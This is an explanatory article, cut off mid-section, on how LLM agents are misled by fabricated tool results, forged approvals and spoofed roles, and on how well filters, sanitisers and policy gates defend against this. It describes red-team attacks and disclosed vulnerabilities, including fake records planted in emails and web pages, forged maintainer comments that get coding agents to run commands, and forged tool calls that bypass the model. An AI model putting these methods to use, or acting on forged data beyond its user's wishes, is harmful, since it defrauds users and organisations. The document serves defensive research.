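# Protecting LLM agents against fabricated tool results and forged approvals

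## How an agent comes to act on false results and false approvals

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM that carries out a task using tools, which are pieces of software it can call by name, such as an inbox search, a database lookup or a bank transfer. The agent chooses each action based on the text available to it. Some of that text gives facts, such as a supplier's account number, and some gives permission, such as a manager's approval of a payment. If either is false, the agent can do serious harm while following its user's request exactly.

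In a hypothetical company, the accounts department runs an agent that may pay up to 1,000 euros without approval. A finance manager may approve payments of up to 10,000 euros, except those she requests herself. A purchasing clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros. The agent looks up the supplier, and the tool result gives a new bank account, which belongs to a thief. The agent then finds a record in the approval log of the finance manager's approval, which she never gave. It pays the invoice, which is the correct decision given what it has read.

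Either falsehood alone would have done damage. With the false approval record but the correct account number, 4,800 euros would have gone to the right supplier without the consent of anyone entitled to give it. If the approval had been real but the account number false, the manager herself would have approved the payment to the thief, unless she happened to check the number.

### The agent loop

Between the clerk's request and the payment, control passes back and forth between the model and the runtime, which is the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and keeps its history. For the invoice it goes like this:

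1. The runtime adds the clerk's request to the context, meaning all the text the model sees when it decides. The context already holds the developer's instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The runtime sends the context to the model. The model returns a tool call: a structured request that names the supplier lookup and gives the supplier's name as its argument.
3. The runtime runs the lookup and appends the data that comes back, the tool result, to the context.
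4. The runtime sends the longer context to the model, which now calls for the approval log. The runtime fetches the log and appends it too.
5. The model, with an account number and an approval in its context, calls for the transfer. The runtime carries it out.
6. The model produces a message to the clerk in place of another call, and the loop stops.

The model never accesses the bank directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code sits between the model's request and the execution of that request.

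*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in a real product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex sends the entire conversation again with every request, so the model's only record of earlier steps is the copy that the runtime supplies. If someone alters that copy, the model has no other record to check it against. Codex confines its own shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, to a sandbox. It also adds a message to the conversation that describes the sandbox and explains when to ask the user for permission. This message only informs the model, so a false one would not change the sandbox's restrictions on the tool. Codex does not sandbox tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

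### Results, history and approvals all arrive as text

Runtimes label what they send to the model. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Other companies use different conventions. Anthropic, for example, has developers return tool results in a new user-role message, inside a block marked as a tool result. In either case, labels and contents end up in one stream of text, and the model tends to follow the labels because it was trained to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A database engine can keep a query separate from its data so that it never runs the data as a command, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (the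 next small piece of text) and enforces no such boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how strongly models identify the source of a text by how it sounds rather than by its role label. The researchers wrapped neutral passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then ran it on real user messages with the label switched from user to tool. The result barely changed. Across four models, the classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. The models' internal representation of the role therefore followed the sound of the text more than its label. Adding a plain sentence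 that said the next lines came from the user also pushed the classifier's result toward the user role.

The classifier's reading also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the planted command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text. The four models in the label-switching test had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work, so the finding about the models' internals may not carry over to the biggest commercial systems.

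A behavioural test from the same paper does include commercial models, among them the GPT-5 family of 2025. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. Five of the six models obeyed in 0 to 2% of attempts, and the sixth in 26%. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts on all six. Much of the effect came from the passage's style. In a companion test on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks from memory and do not really perceive who is speaking. The near-zero rates for the plain command still show that training helps, at least against attacks that resemble those in training.

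Better perception of roles would help with the thief's email but not with the approval log. Even if the model could identify with certainty that a line of text came from the log, a forged approval could match a genuine one word for word, leaving the model no basis for treating them differently. The information that distinguishes them, such as who wrote the entry, when, and about which payment, has to come from somewhere other than the wording.

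### Who can falsify

Outsiders can write content that a tool later reads, even when the tool is working correctly. In the invoice case, the thief sends an email with false information in the body, and the inbox search returns it unaltered. Nearly anybody can attempt this, since it takes only an email address or access to a comment box.

A tool can also return false results by itself. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists malicious plugins and compromised outside services among the threats and recommends treating all tool output as untrusted. Even without an attack, a supplier register with a bug or an out-of-date copy of its data can return the wrong account. The result then comes from the right tool in the right format, and no passage in it looks out of place.

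Anyone who can edit the stored conversation history, the agent's long-term memory or the approval log can also insert false results or approvals. Dehghantanha identifies writable memory as the usual precondition for attacks on an agent's state, and lists insiders with direct access to configuration and data as a class of adversary. Such an edit doesn't depend on stylistic tricks, because the runtime loads the altered entry and sends it to the model with the same status as the original.

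The agent itself is the easiest source of false results and approvals to overlook. Every turn in Codex ends with a message from the model. In Bolin's example, it is a report that the agent has added a file the user asked for. The message ends the turn whether or not the file exists, and it goes back into the context as history on the next turn. The agent can also introduce errors when a conversation outgrows a set limit and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, that version was a summary written by the model. If the finance manager wrote "looks fine, but which account is this?" and the summary kept only "looks fine", the agent would have created a false approval without any attacker being involved.

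These sources of falsehood need different defences. Proof that a result came from the supplier register will expose a later edit to that result, but it won't help if the register itself lists the thief's bank account.

### Planted commands and planted facts

Most work on attacks through content has dealt with instruction injection, in which the model obeys planted text as if it were a command from its user or developer. For example, an attacker might send an email telling the agent to pay a certain account at once. In false-data injection, the planted text passes for data that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the sender's name on an email or the output of an earlier tool call, and contains no command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines both attacks and calls the second agent data injection.

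Let $I$ be the instructions in the context. Let $D_T$ be the trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates by its own logic (the sender field of an email, the name of the tool that ran), and $D_U$ the untrusted data, which outsiders can influence (the email's body). The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part, and the sign $\|$ means that one text sits inside or beside another. Instruction injection succeeds when the model responds almost as if the attacker's text stood among the instructions:

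$$LLM(I,\ (D_T,\ D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A,\ (D_T,\ D_U))$$

False-data injection succeeds when the model responds almost as if the same text stood among the trusted data:

$$LLM(I,\ (D_T,\ D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I,\ (D_T \| D_A,\ D_U))$$

The attacker has the same access in both cases, but the cases differ in which boundary the model fails to keep. In the invoice case, a false-data injection succeeds when the model mistakes the body of an email for an entry in the supplier register. The agent continues the clerk's task and pays the invoice, but to the wrong account. A defence that looks for stray commands, or for an agent that has wandered off its task, will not detect the attack.

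The definitions assume that the tools are honest and that the attacker can only write content. A hostile register or an edited log puts false data directly into $D_T$. The model then interprets the structure of its context correctly but still draws false conclusions about the world, so even a perfect separation of trusted from untrusted data would not prevent these errors.

### Two older ideas from computer security

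Security engineers faced both problems long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for computers shared by many people. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also concluded that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change and the remembered result must then be updated.

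An approval log records decisions that people made earlier. An entry may concern a different invoice, or the person who approved it may since have moved to another job. An agent that reads "approved" and pays is relying on the earlier decision without checking whether it applies to the current payment.

The other idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were also in the compiler's directory, and one user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the name of his output file. The operating system checked that the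 compiler had the licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

The system did check for permission to write to the billing records, but it accepted the compiler's own permission for a write the user had requested. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's colleagues added a way for programs to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a particular file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for a file he was entitled to change, and could not have produced one for the billing records.

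The accounts agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company supplies the authority to pay, the thief supplies the account number, and the bank receives a valid order from the company. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, unlike the compiler, they cannot be fully fixed. He would focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the agent can do however confused the model becomes. He also likes a rule from a public exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is simple, but it would stop the agent from paying a supplier's emailed invoice once it had read it.

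### Where a check can stand

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and permission in agents, describe the underlying mismatch in terms of belief, intention and permission. Each tool result updates what the agent takes to be true, and its plans follow, while its permissions stay as somebody set them at the start. The accounts agent is as free to call for a transfer after reading the thief's email as it was before. They place controls where data enters, in the planning, at the permission check and in the logs. In the invoice case a check can stand in four places:

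- On the text, before the model reads it or acts on it: does the email contain something that poses as a command or as a register entry?
- On the result: did the account number come from the real supplier register, in answer to this lookup, and is it still the supplier's account?
- On the call, in code outside the model that can stop the transfer before it runs: may this agent send 4,800 euros to this account?
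- On the approval: did a finance manager with the power to approve 4,800 euros approve this payment to this account, did somebody else request it, and has no earlier payment already used her approval?

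## How false tool results reach the model

The thief in the invoice case can only send an email. The agent will use his account number only if it mistakes part of that email for something with more authority, such as an entry in the supplier register or a message from the clerk. An attacker who can supply or edit the stored conversation doesn't need the agent to make that mistake, because he can label his text as coming from the register or the clerk. In 2026 researchers also found products in which a forged tool call ran without anything reaching the model.

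### Planted text that the model reads as a separate record

An inbox search returns each email as a set of labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address and an ID number, which Choi and colleagues class as trusted data. Whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body, which are untrusted but appear within a few characters of the trusted fields in the same tool result. An attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one email and the start of another, from a sender of his choice. The attack succeeds if the model treats the second email as real.

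Ordinary software doesn't make this mistake. JSON, a common text format for structured data, uses punctuation to mark where each field begins and ends, and the program that reads it (a parser) applies fixed rules to that punctuation. When the mail tool writes an email into JSON, it marks any such punctuation in the body as plain text, which programmers call escaping. The parser always follows these marks, so it finds a single email, whatever the body contains. Older attacks on databases and websites also planted punctuation in data, but they worked only if the punctuation exactly matched the program's syntax and a developer had forgotten to escape it.

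A model predicts from the whole passage rather than applying fixed rules for punctuation, so text laid out like an email record still resembles one when its punctuation is escaped or wrong. Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of planted punctuation on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, including some unrelated to JSON, and the attack succeeded in 35.8 to 43.3% of attempts with every kind. The layout mattered more. Across six models, a complete fake record worked in 31.3 to 43.3% of attempts, compared with 11.8 to 20.0% for loose fake fields that formed no valid record. A tool developer who escapes output correctly has therefore done everything the format requires but may not prevent the attack.

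These figures come from 157 test cases. In 112 of them, the tool result was JSON containing calendar events, cloud files, emails, academic paper reviews, or GitHub discussions, mostly taken from real services. The other 45 used a numbered plain-text list of the buttons and passages on a web page. The researchers gave each model one tool result and one question, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned the planted value. All the models date from the second half of 2025.

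| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

With no attack, the same models answered 81.2 to 84.8% of the JSON questions and nearly all of the web questions correctly, so confusion about the format doesn't explain the results. Larger models weren't reliably better protected on JSON. Gemini 3 Pro did 12 points better than Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude Opus 4.5 did only 3 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini.

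The web figures need more caution because they are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each rests on a small number of attacks. The web agents that the researchers imitated also don't escape text from the page, so the attacker could copy the real punctuation exactly. When the punctuation was inexact, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20% and 53.3%. Part of the weakness on web pages therefore comes from missing escaping, an old problem that developers know how to fix.

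### Demonstrations on products

Choi and colleagues then attacked agents that people can install. A web agent gives each element of a page a number. The model outputs a number, and the agent's code looks up the matching element and clicks it. On a test shop, the researchers posted a product review containing text that looked like a "read more" button but carried the number of the real purchase button. When asked to summarise the reviews, the agent chose the fake button's number and so bought the product. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It changed only the text that the model read, so the code's list of elements stayed correct.

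The attack failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that the attacker can't predict. In tests on bare models, random identifiers cut the web-page attack's success rate to zero on all six models when the attacker guessed wrong or didn't guess. A correct guess brought it back to between 60 and 100%. The models were no better at recognising a fake button, so the protection depended on the attacker not knowing which number to put on it.

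In the next demonstration, researchers faked the author of a comment. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix an error by applying what the project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. Naming the maintainer is a sensible precaution because anybody can post there, and the agents generally refused commands from strangers. The researchers posted a comment containing text that looked like a second comment, in which a maintainer recommended a command. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed the command to the maintainer and ran it. By default, all three ask the user before running a command, but Claude Code's request described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, so a user who read it carefully would have seen the same false attribution.

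In another attack on the same three products, the researchers faked the record of a check. The user asks the agent to review a stranger's code change and merge it into the project if it looks good. The agent normally reads the stranger's description of the change and then fetches the code. In this attack, the description included a fake call to fetch the code, followed by a harmless result. The agent treated the fake result as the code it had fetched, approved it and moved to merge the real change, which was malicious. In the invoice case, the thief's email could similarly include a fake record of a completed register lookup that returned his account number. The agent would then have no reason to run the real lookup.

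The attacker has to know how the product lays out its data. The researchers recovered the layout for every product they attacked. When a company's own servers built the layout, they had to get the model to reveal it, which they don't consider guaranteed to work. The attack also worked where planted commands no longer do. In simulated office tasks, an agent running GPT-5.2 without added defences obeyed 0.2% of planted commands but acted on 49.1% of the planted data.

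Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all four vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Woohyuk Choi later told The Hacker News, a computer security news site, that the three large companies had confirmed the attack as valid and that his team knew of no released or planned fix.

### Text that imitates another speaker

An attacker can also imitate the user. Earlier, Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called role spoofing, which combines a convincing user message with a forgery of the formatting that normally surrounds one.

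Forged formatting should be easy to detect. When the runtime converts a conversation into tokens, it marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, followed by the speaker's label. Ordinary text can't produce those tokens, so if a web page spells one out, the model receives ordinary tokens instead. To find the true source of any passage, the model only has to locate the last special token before it and use the label that follows. According to Edelman and colleagues, even a small two-layer network could do this.

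Researchers tested large models on simulated office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted malicious commands. Models refuse some of these commands even when the user gives them, so the researchers measured how often each model obeyed a command from the user and how often it obeyed the same command inside a tool result.

| Model | Complied with the tool result | Complied with the user | Tool result as a share of user |
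|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 refused most of the commands, but it refused them no more often when they came from a tool result than when they came from the user. (The share slightly above 100% is probably noise.) Opus 4.8 refused somewhat more often when the commands came from a tool result, so the newer model was worse at telling the user from an impostor.

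The second test used harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The researchers drew the user's task and the planted task from the same pool, so a model could not reject the planted one for looking harmful. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. This is the more worrying result for the accounts agent, since paying a supplier is something its user would ask for. If the agent accepts approvals in the conversation, an attacker could also forge one by planting a fake message from the finance manager.

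Both tests gave the attacker more freedom than real attackers often have. The researchers could put any text into the tool result, and it reached the model unchanged. Real tools may escape or remove some of that text, which could lower the attacks' success rates. But Choi and colleagues found that models misread escaped punctuation too, so it would be rash to count on lower rates.

Models trained to resist planted commands still fail on false tool results. Edelman and colleagues suggest that this is because models rely on cues such as wording and apparent message boundaries to judge where text came from. They gave models a finished conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. One version used misleading wording without fake boundaries, and the other put fake boundaries around random text from the web. Misleading wording fooled GPT-5.4 more often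 than fake boundaries did, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never fooled by the wording but failed on the boundaries. Style is therefore only one of the cues models use, and how much they rely on each cue varies by model.

Training can change how much a model relies on wording or boundaries without solving the problem. Edelman and colleagues built a toy two-layer model and trained it on conversations in stages. It relied on wording after ordinary training, and further training against misleading wording made it rely on boundaries instead, including fake ones. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available 27-billion-parameter model. Training against fake boundaries didn't protect it from misleading wording. Training against misleading wording raised its accuracy on a few kinds of fake boundary, to 36.2% at most, but didn't help against imitations of Qwen's own format.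 The researchers accept that future models may overcome this attack if companies train them on it, but doubt that adding examples one kind at a time will teach a model the correct rule.

The runtime always has a record of each token's true source, so their own defence only has to detect the source that the model has assigned to it. The researchers first tried asking the model, which worked until the attacker included an instruction to give a false answer. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier like the one that Ye and colleagues had run on models' activations. They trained it on conversations made of random tokens, so it could not learn anything about style. The runtime raises an alarm if the probe finds that the model is treating part of a tool result as something other than tool output. The probe separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly on kinds of attack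 absent from its training. It also did better than probes trained on examples of real attacks when false alarms were held to 1% or less.

Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to install such a probe. The probe also detects only confusion about a text's role, such as user or tool. If a real GitHub result contains a comment forged to look like a maintainer's, the model correctly treats the comment as tool output but attributes it to the wrong person, so the probe would probably not detect it.

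### Conversation history that an outsider supplies

Codex sends the model the whole conversation with every request. In some applications, the user's own browser or program stores that conversation between requests and sends it back. A dishonest user can then add a tool result that no tool returned, and the runtime will label it as a genuine one. The probe of Edelman and colleagues would find no mismatch, because the record of who said what is itself false.

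Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, shows how this could work with Varda, a fictional AI travel agent created at the security company Akamai. Varda can search for flights, take payments and make bookings. It is instructed not to confirm a booking without a record of a successful payment, but it uses its own conversation as that record. The attacker inserts a made-up payment result into the conversation, including the transaction number that the booking tool requires, and Varda books the flight.

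Amit's remedy is to have each tool check its own inputs instead of relying on the agent. The booking tool would look up the transaction number in the payment database and find no match. It would also have to check that the customer, flight and amount match and that no earlier booking used the payment, because otherwise the number of another customer's payment would pass. Varda is an illustrative example with no reported success rate, but real products had a more direct version of the same weakness.

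### Forged calls that skipped the model

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of Stealth, presented flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the common fault lay between the model's request for a tool and the tool's execution, where the software accepted data formatted as a tool call or an approval without verifying its source. In several cases the model never ran, so its training, its instructions and any filter on its text could not help. The damage depended on which tools the agent had, and an attacker gained nothing from an agent with no sensitive tools.

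AWS's AgentCore service runs agents for customers. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, that let the service directly run a ready-made tool call placed in the last message of a request. The attacker needed valid credentials for the service and could reach only the tools that the customer had configured. AWS now rejects such calls before they reach the agent loop. It applied the fix to its own servers by 31 July 2026, so customers had nothing to install.

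On 5 August, The Hacker News found the same shortcut still in Strands, an open-source project. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AgentCore's service runs on Strands. Somebody had proposed removing the shortcut in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. The researchers said that AWS regards this as the customer's responsibility. In its documentation, Strands Agents tells developers to build the message history from their own application and never from input that a caller can shape. It says developers who have to accept such input should remove any tool calls from the end of it, but warns that forged tool results elsewhere in the history will still reach the model.

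AWS's position has some merit. A library can't know where an application got its history, and an application that lets strangers write that history would remain open to the trick used on Varda even without the shortcut. But removing the shortcut would have prevented the more reliable attack. A forged call runs every time, with exactly the arguments the attacker wrote, while a forged result still has to lead the model to the wrong action, and the model may notice something odd.

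The flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, comes closest to the false entry in the approval log. ADK lets a developer mark a tool as needing confirmation from a person. An attacker who could insert events into the stored session could forge that confirmation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the software did not check that the tool belonged to the running agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched those of the original call. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists version 2.5.0 of the Python toolkit as the fix. The flaw's severity score, 9.3, was the highest of the scores.

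The checks that Google added compare a confirmation with the call it refers to, but they don't establish who sent it. As NVD describes them, they would stop an attacker from using a confirmation to run a tool or pass arguments that the agent never proposed. They might not stop the attacker from confirming a call that was waiting for the manager's approval.

The same release fixed a second flaw in ADK, in an optional mode that lets an agent resume interrupted work. In that mode, a user's message could contain a tool call, and the software could run it as if the model had made it. ADK now rejects tool calls in users' messages. Google issued no separate catalogue number for this flaw, which did not affect the default settings.

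Vercel's software runs the coding agents Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox and passes their requests to tools outside it, which may read secrets or deploy software. To exploit either of its two flaws, an attacker needed malicious code already running in the sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the Codex version accepted requests from any process whose command line mentioned the path of an approved helper script. Any malicious code in the sandbox could meet that condition, including code in a package the project depended on. The attack also required Linux and an active session with at least one outside tool. Vercel removed the rule in version 1.0.29, and the software now accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, one-time authorisation for the same tool and input, created when the software detects the model making the call. NVD gives the same remedy for OpenCode, in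 version 1.0.28. Both flaws have a severity score of 6.3.

Vercel had fixed a forged-approval problem of its own in June, after a report it credited to Anthropic's security team and Claude. A release note, *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.0-canary.170*, describes how a user's program could send back a conversation containing a tool call already marked as approved. The server then ran the call with whatever arguments the program had chosen. It now rechecks the arguments and the approval policy before running a call. If the developer has turned the feature on, it also checks a cryptographic signature on the approval.

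### Use outside research

There is little public evidence that criminals use any of these attacks. The Hacker News knew of no case of the attack described by Choi and colleagues other than their own demonstrations. As of early August 2026, the notices about the AWS, Google and Vercel flaws did not address whether anyone had exploited them before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi had given their attack code to the vendors but had not published it. The one contrary sign is *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, which mentions reports of real incidents involving the Vercel Codex flaw. This is weak evidence, because the entry mentions them in a single unsupported sentence and NVD's record of the same flaw mentions none.

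The lack of reports is not very reassuring, because a successful attack of this kind would be hard to recognise. In the invoice case, the log would show that the agent looked up a supplier, found an approval and paid the bill, as the clerk had asked. To discover the fraud, someone would have to compare the account number with the register itself, or ask the finance manager whether she had approved the payment.

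## What filtering text stops and what it misses

A text filter checks or cleans the text that the model reads or writes. It can be a program that scans incoming emails for hidden commands, or a habit trained into the model, such as ignoring orders in a tool result. Filters now stop most planted commands of familiar kinds. They do much worse against planted facts, such as a thief's account number in place of the real one, because most of them look for commands, which a false fact doesn't contain.

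### How each kind of filter works

Developers build the first filter into the model. They train it to treat messages from the developer and the user as instructions, and tool results as data to use but not obey. Some also fine-tune it on examples of attacks. This training teaches the model to separate instructions from data, but Choi and colleagues point out that it gives no protection within the data, for example between an email's sender field and its body.

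An input classifier is a program that reads incoming text before the model does and flags anything that resembles an attack. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes three common methods. Hand-written patterns catch known phrases quickly but miss paraphrases. Small trained models handle paraphrases better but raise false alarms on harmless text about attacks, such as a security bulletin. The third method compares the text with a store of past attacks, so it misses attacks that resemble none of them.

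An output checker examines what the agent is about to do. Usually, a second model reads the user's request and the proposed tool call and decides whether the call serves the request. If the user asked for a summary and the agent is about to upload a file, the checker should flag the upload. A system called MELON checks tool calls by running the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes the same tool call, text in the results probably caused it, and MELON flags the call.

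Sanitisers change text without checking whether it is malicious. They strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from fields that outsiders control, so that an email's body looks less like a separate record. Random field names serve the same purpose without changing the body. The runtime adds an unpredictable suffix to the name of every real field and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it, so attackers can't write a convincing fake field unless they guess the suffix.

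Developers can run several of these filters at the point where tool results return to the model, a design Munirathinam calls a Tool-Result Boundary Gate. The runtime intercepts each result and runs the detectors on it before adding it to the context. It then blocks the result, adds a warning, or marks the suspicious part as quoted text, according to rules the operator sets for each tool or type of attack. The model needs no retraining, and nothing a tool returns can skip the check. Munirathinam counts four other research prototypes from April to July 2026 that use the same idea, but he warns that the gate can't replace limits on what the tools may do. The detectors still have to recognise an attack from its text, wherever they run.

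### False data against each defence

Choi and colleagues tested filters and other defences on the same tasks. They gave a GPT-5.2 agent 96 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, and attacked it with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections and 108 false-data attacks of their own. They checked the agent's tool calls, its final answer and any changes to the simulated environment to decide whether each attack had succeeded.

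Instruction injection succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts without added defences and in at most 0.7% with any of them. The low rate is mostly due to GPT-5.2's training, since the agent rarely failed even when undefended. The input classifier, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged only 326 of the 935 commands.

The false-data attacks went very differently:

| Defence | How it works | False-data attacks that succeeded |
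|---|---|---|
| No added defence | GPT-5.2 relies on its own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier flags incoming text that resembles a planted command | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One part of the agent plans the steps, and separate parts carry them out | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Real fields carry a suffix that the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
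| CaMeL without policies | One model chooses the tool calls, and another, with no tools, reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | CaMeL also labels where data came from and applies rules to its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | A policy gate refuses tool calls that break written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Strict data-flow tracking also follows the indirect influence of untrusted data | 0% |

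Each of the 108 attacks counts for almost a percentage point. Prompt Guard and no added defence differ by one attack, and Progent and CaMeL without policies differ by three, so the table can't reliably rank either pair. CaMeL's normal mode also lost some of the labels on untrusted data because of what the researchers concluded was a bug, and it might have done better otherwise.

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person, but its stated reason was right for only one of those. For the other 13, the reason was unrelated to the false data. A reviewer who investigated that reason and found nothing wrong might well let the action proceed.

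CaMeL's strict mode gave complete protection but sharply reduced benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly when nobody attacks it. Benign utility fell from 86.5% with no added defence (about 83 of 96 tasks) to 36.5% (about 35 tasks). Random field names and Progent kept it at 83.3% and 81.4%, but each let more than a fifth of the attacks succeed.

### Why a false fact passes

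A filter can look for commands in the incoming text or for actions the user didn't request. A false-data attack can work without either.

In the invoice case, the thief's email might contain a fake register entry with his own account number. The model's training doesn't help, because the entry contains no instruction for the model to refuse. An input classifier finds only a company name and an account number, which also appear in honest emails about invoices. An output checker compares the clerk's request to pay the supplier's invoice with a transfer of 4,800 euros labelled as payment of that invoice, and the two match. The checker would need the supplier's real account number to detect the fraud, but it has only the same context that misled the agent.

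A sanitiser might break up the fake entry by removing its punctuation. Having the runtime add a random suffix to field names might also help, because the fake entry wouldn't have the suffix. Both methods work only while the register is correct. If someone has changed the account number in the register itself, there is no fake punctuation to remove, and the runtime adds the correct suffix even though the number is wrong.

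### The cost of cleaning the text

Because models accept so many kinds of fake punctuation, a sanitiser has to remove a wide range of characters. In their test of six models on single questions, Choi and colleagues found that sanitising JSON data cut the attack success rate from more than 30% to 3.0% or less on every model. On web pages, the rate fell to 8.3% or less for four models but remained at 18.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

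Sanitising also damaged legitimate data, since web addresses and file paths contain some of the characters it removes. Without an attack, the share of questions the models answered correctly fell from more than 80% to between 67.9% and 72.3% on JSON data, and from nearly 100% to between 67.2% and 80.6% on web pages. Choi and colleagues consider the defence impractical for this reason. Sanitising might still suit a field with a narrow format, such as a date, where the tool could remove every unexpected character without losing anything useful.

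Random field names reduced accuracy less. On JSON, they also lowered the attack success rate to 3.0% or less, while the accuracy of the OpenAI and Google models changed by less than one point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 about 7. Attackers who guessed the random suffix in the field names still succeeded in no more than 3.0% of attempts on JSON, but a correct guess defeated the similar defence on web pages.

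The same method let 28.7% of attacks through in the full agent test because many real tasks don't depend on one named field. For example, if the clerk asks for the total of this month's transactions and an attacker has planted an extra transaction in a text field, the agent includes it in the total even though it has the wrong suffix. The method also needs named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect ordinary prose.

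### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Tests often overstate how well filters work, because researchers reuse attack texts written before the filter existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

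In one method, a program tried many attack texts against the defended system and kept those that came closest to working. A language model then revised them, and the program tested the new versions. Other methods trained a language model to write better attacks or used the target model's internal calculations to choose words. The team also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

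The results covered every kind of filter except sanitisers:

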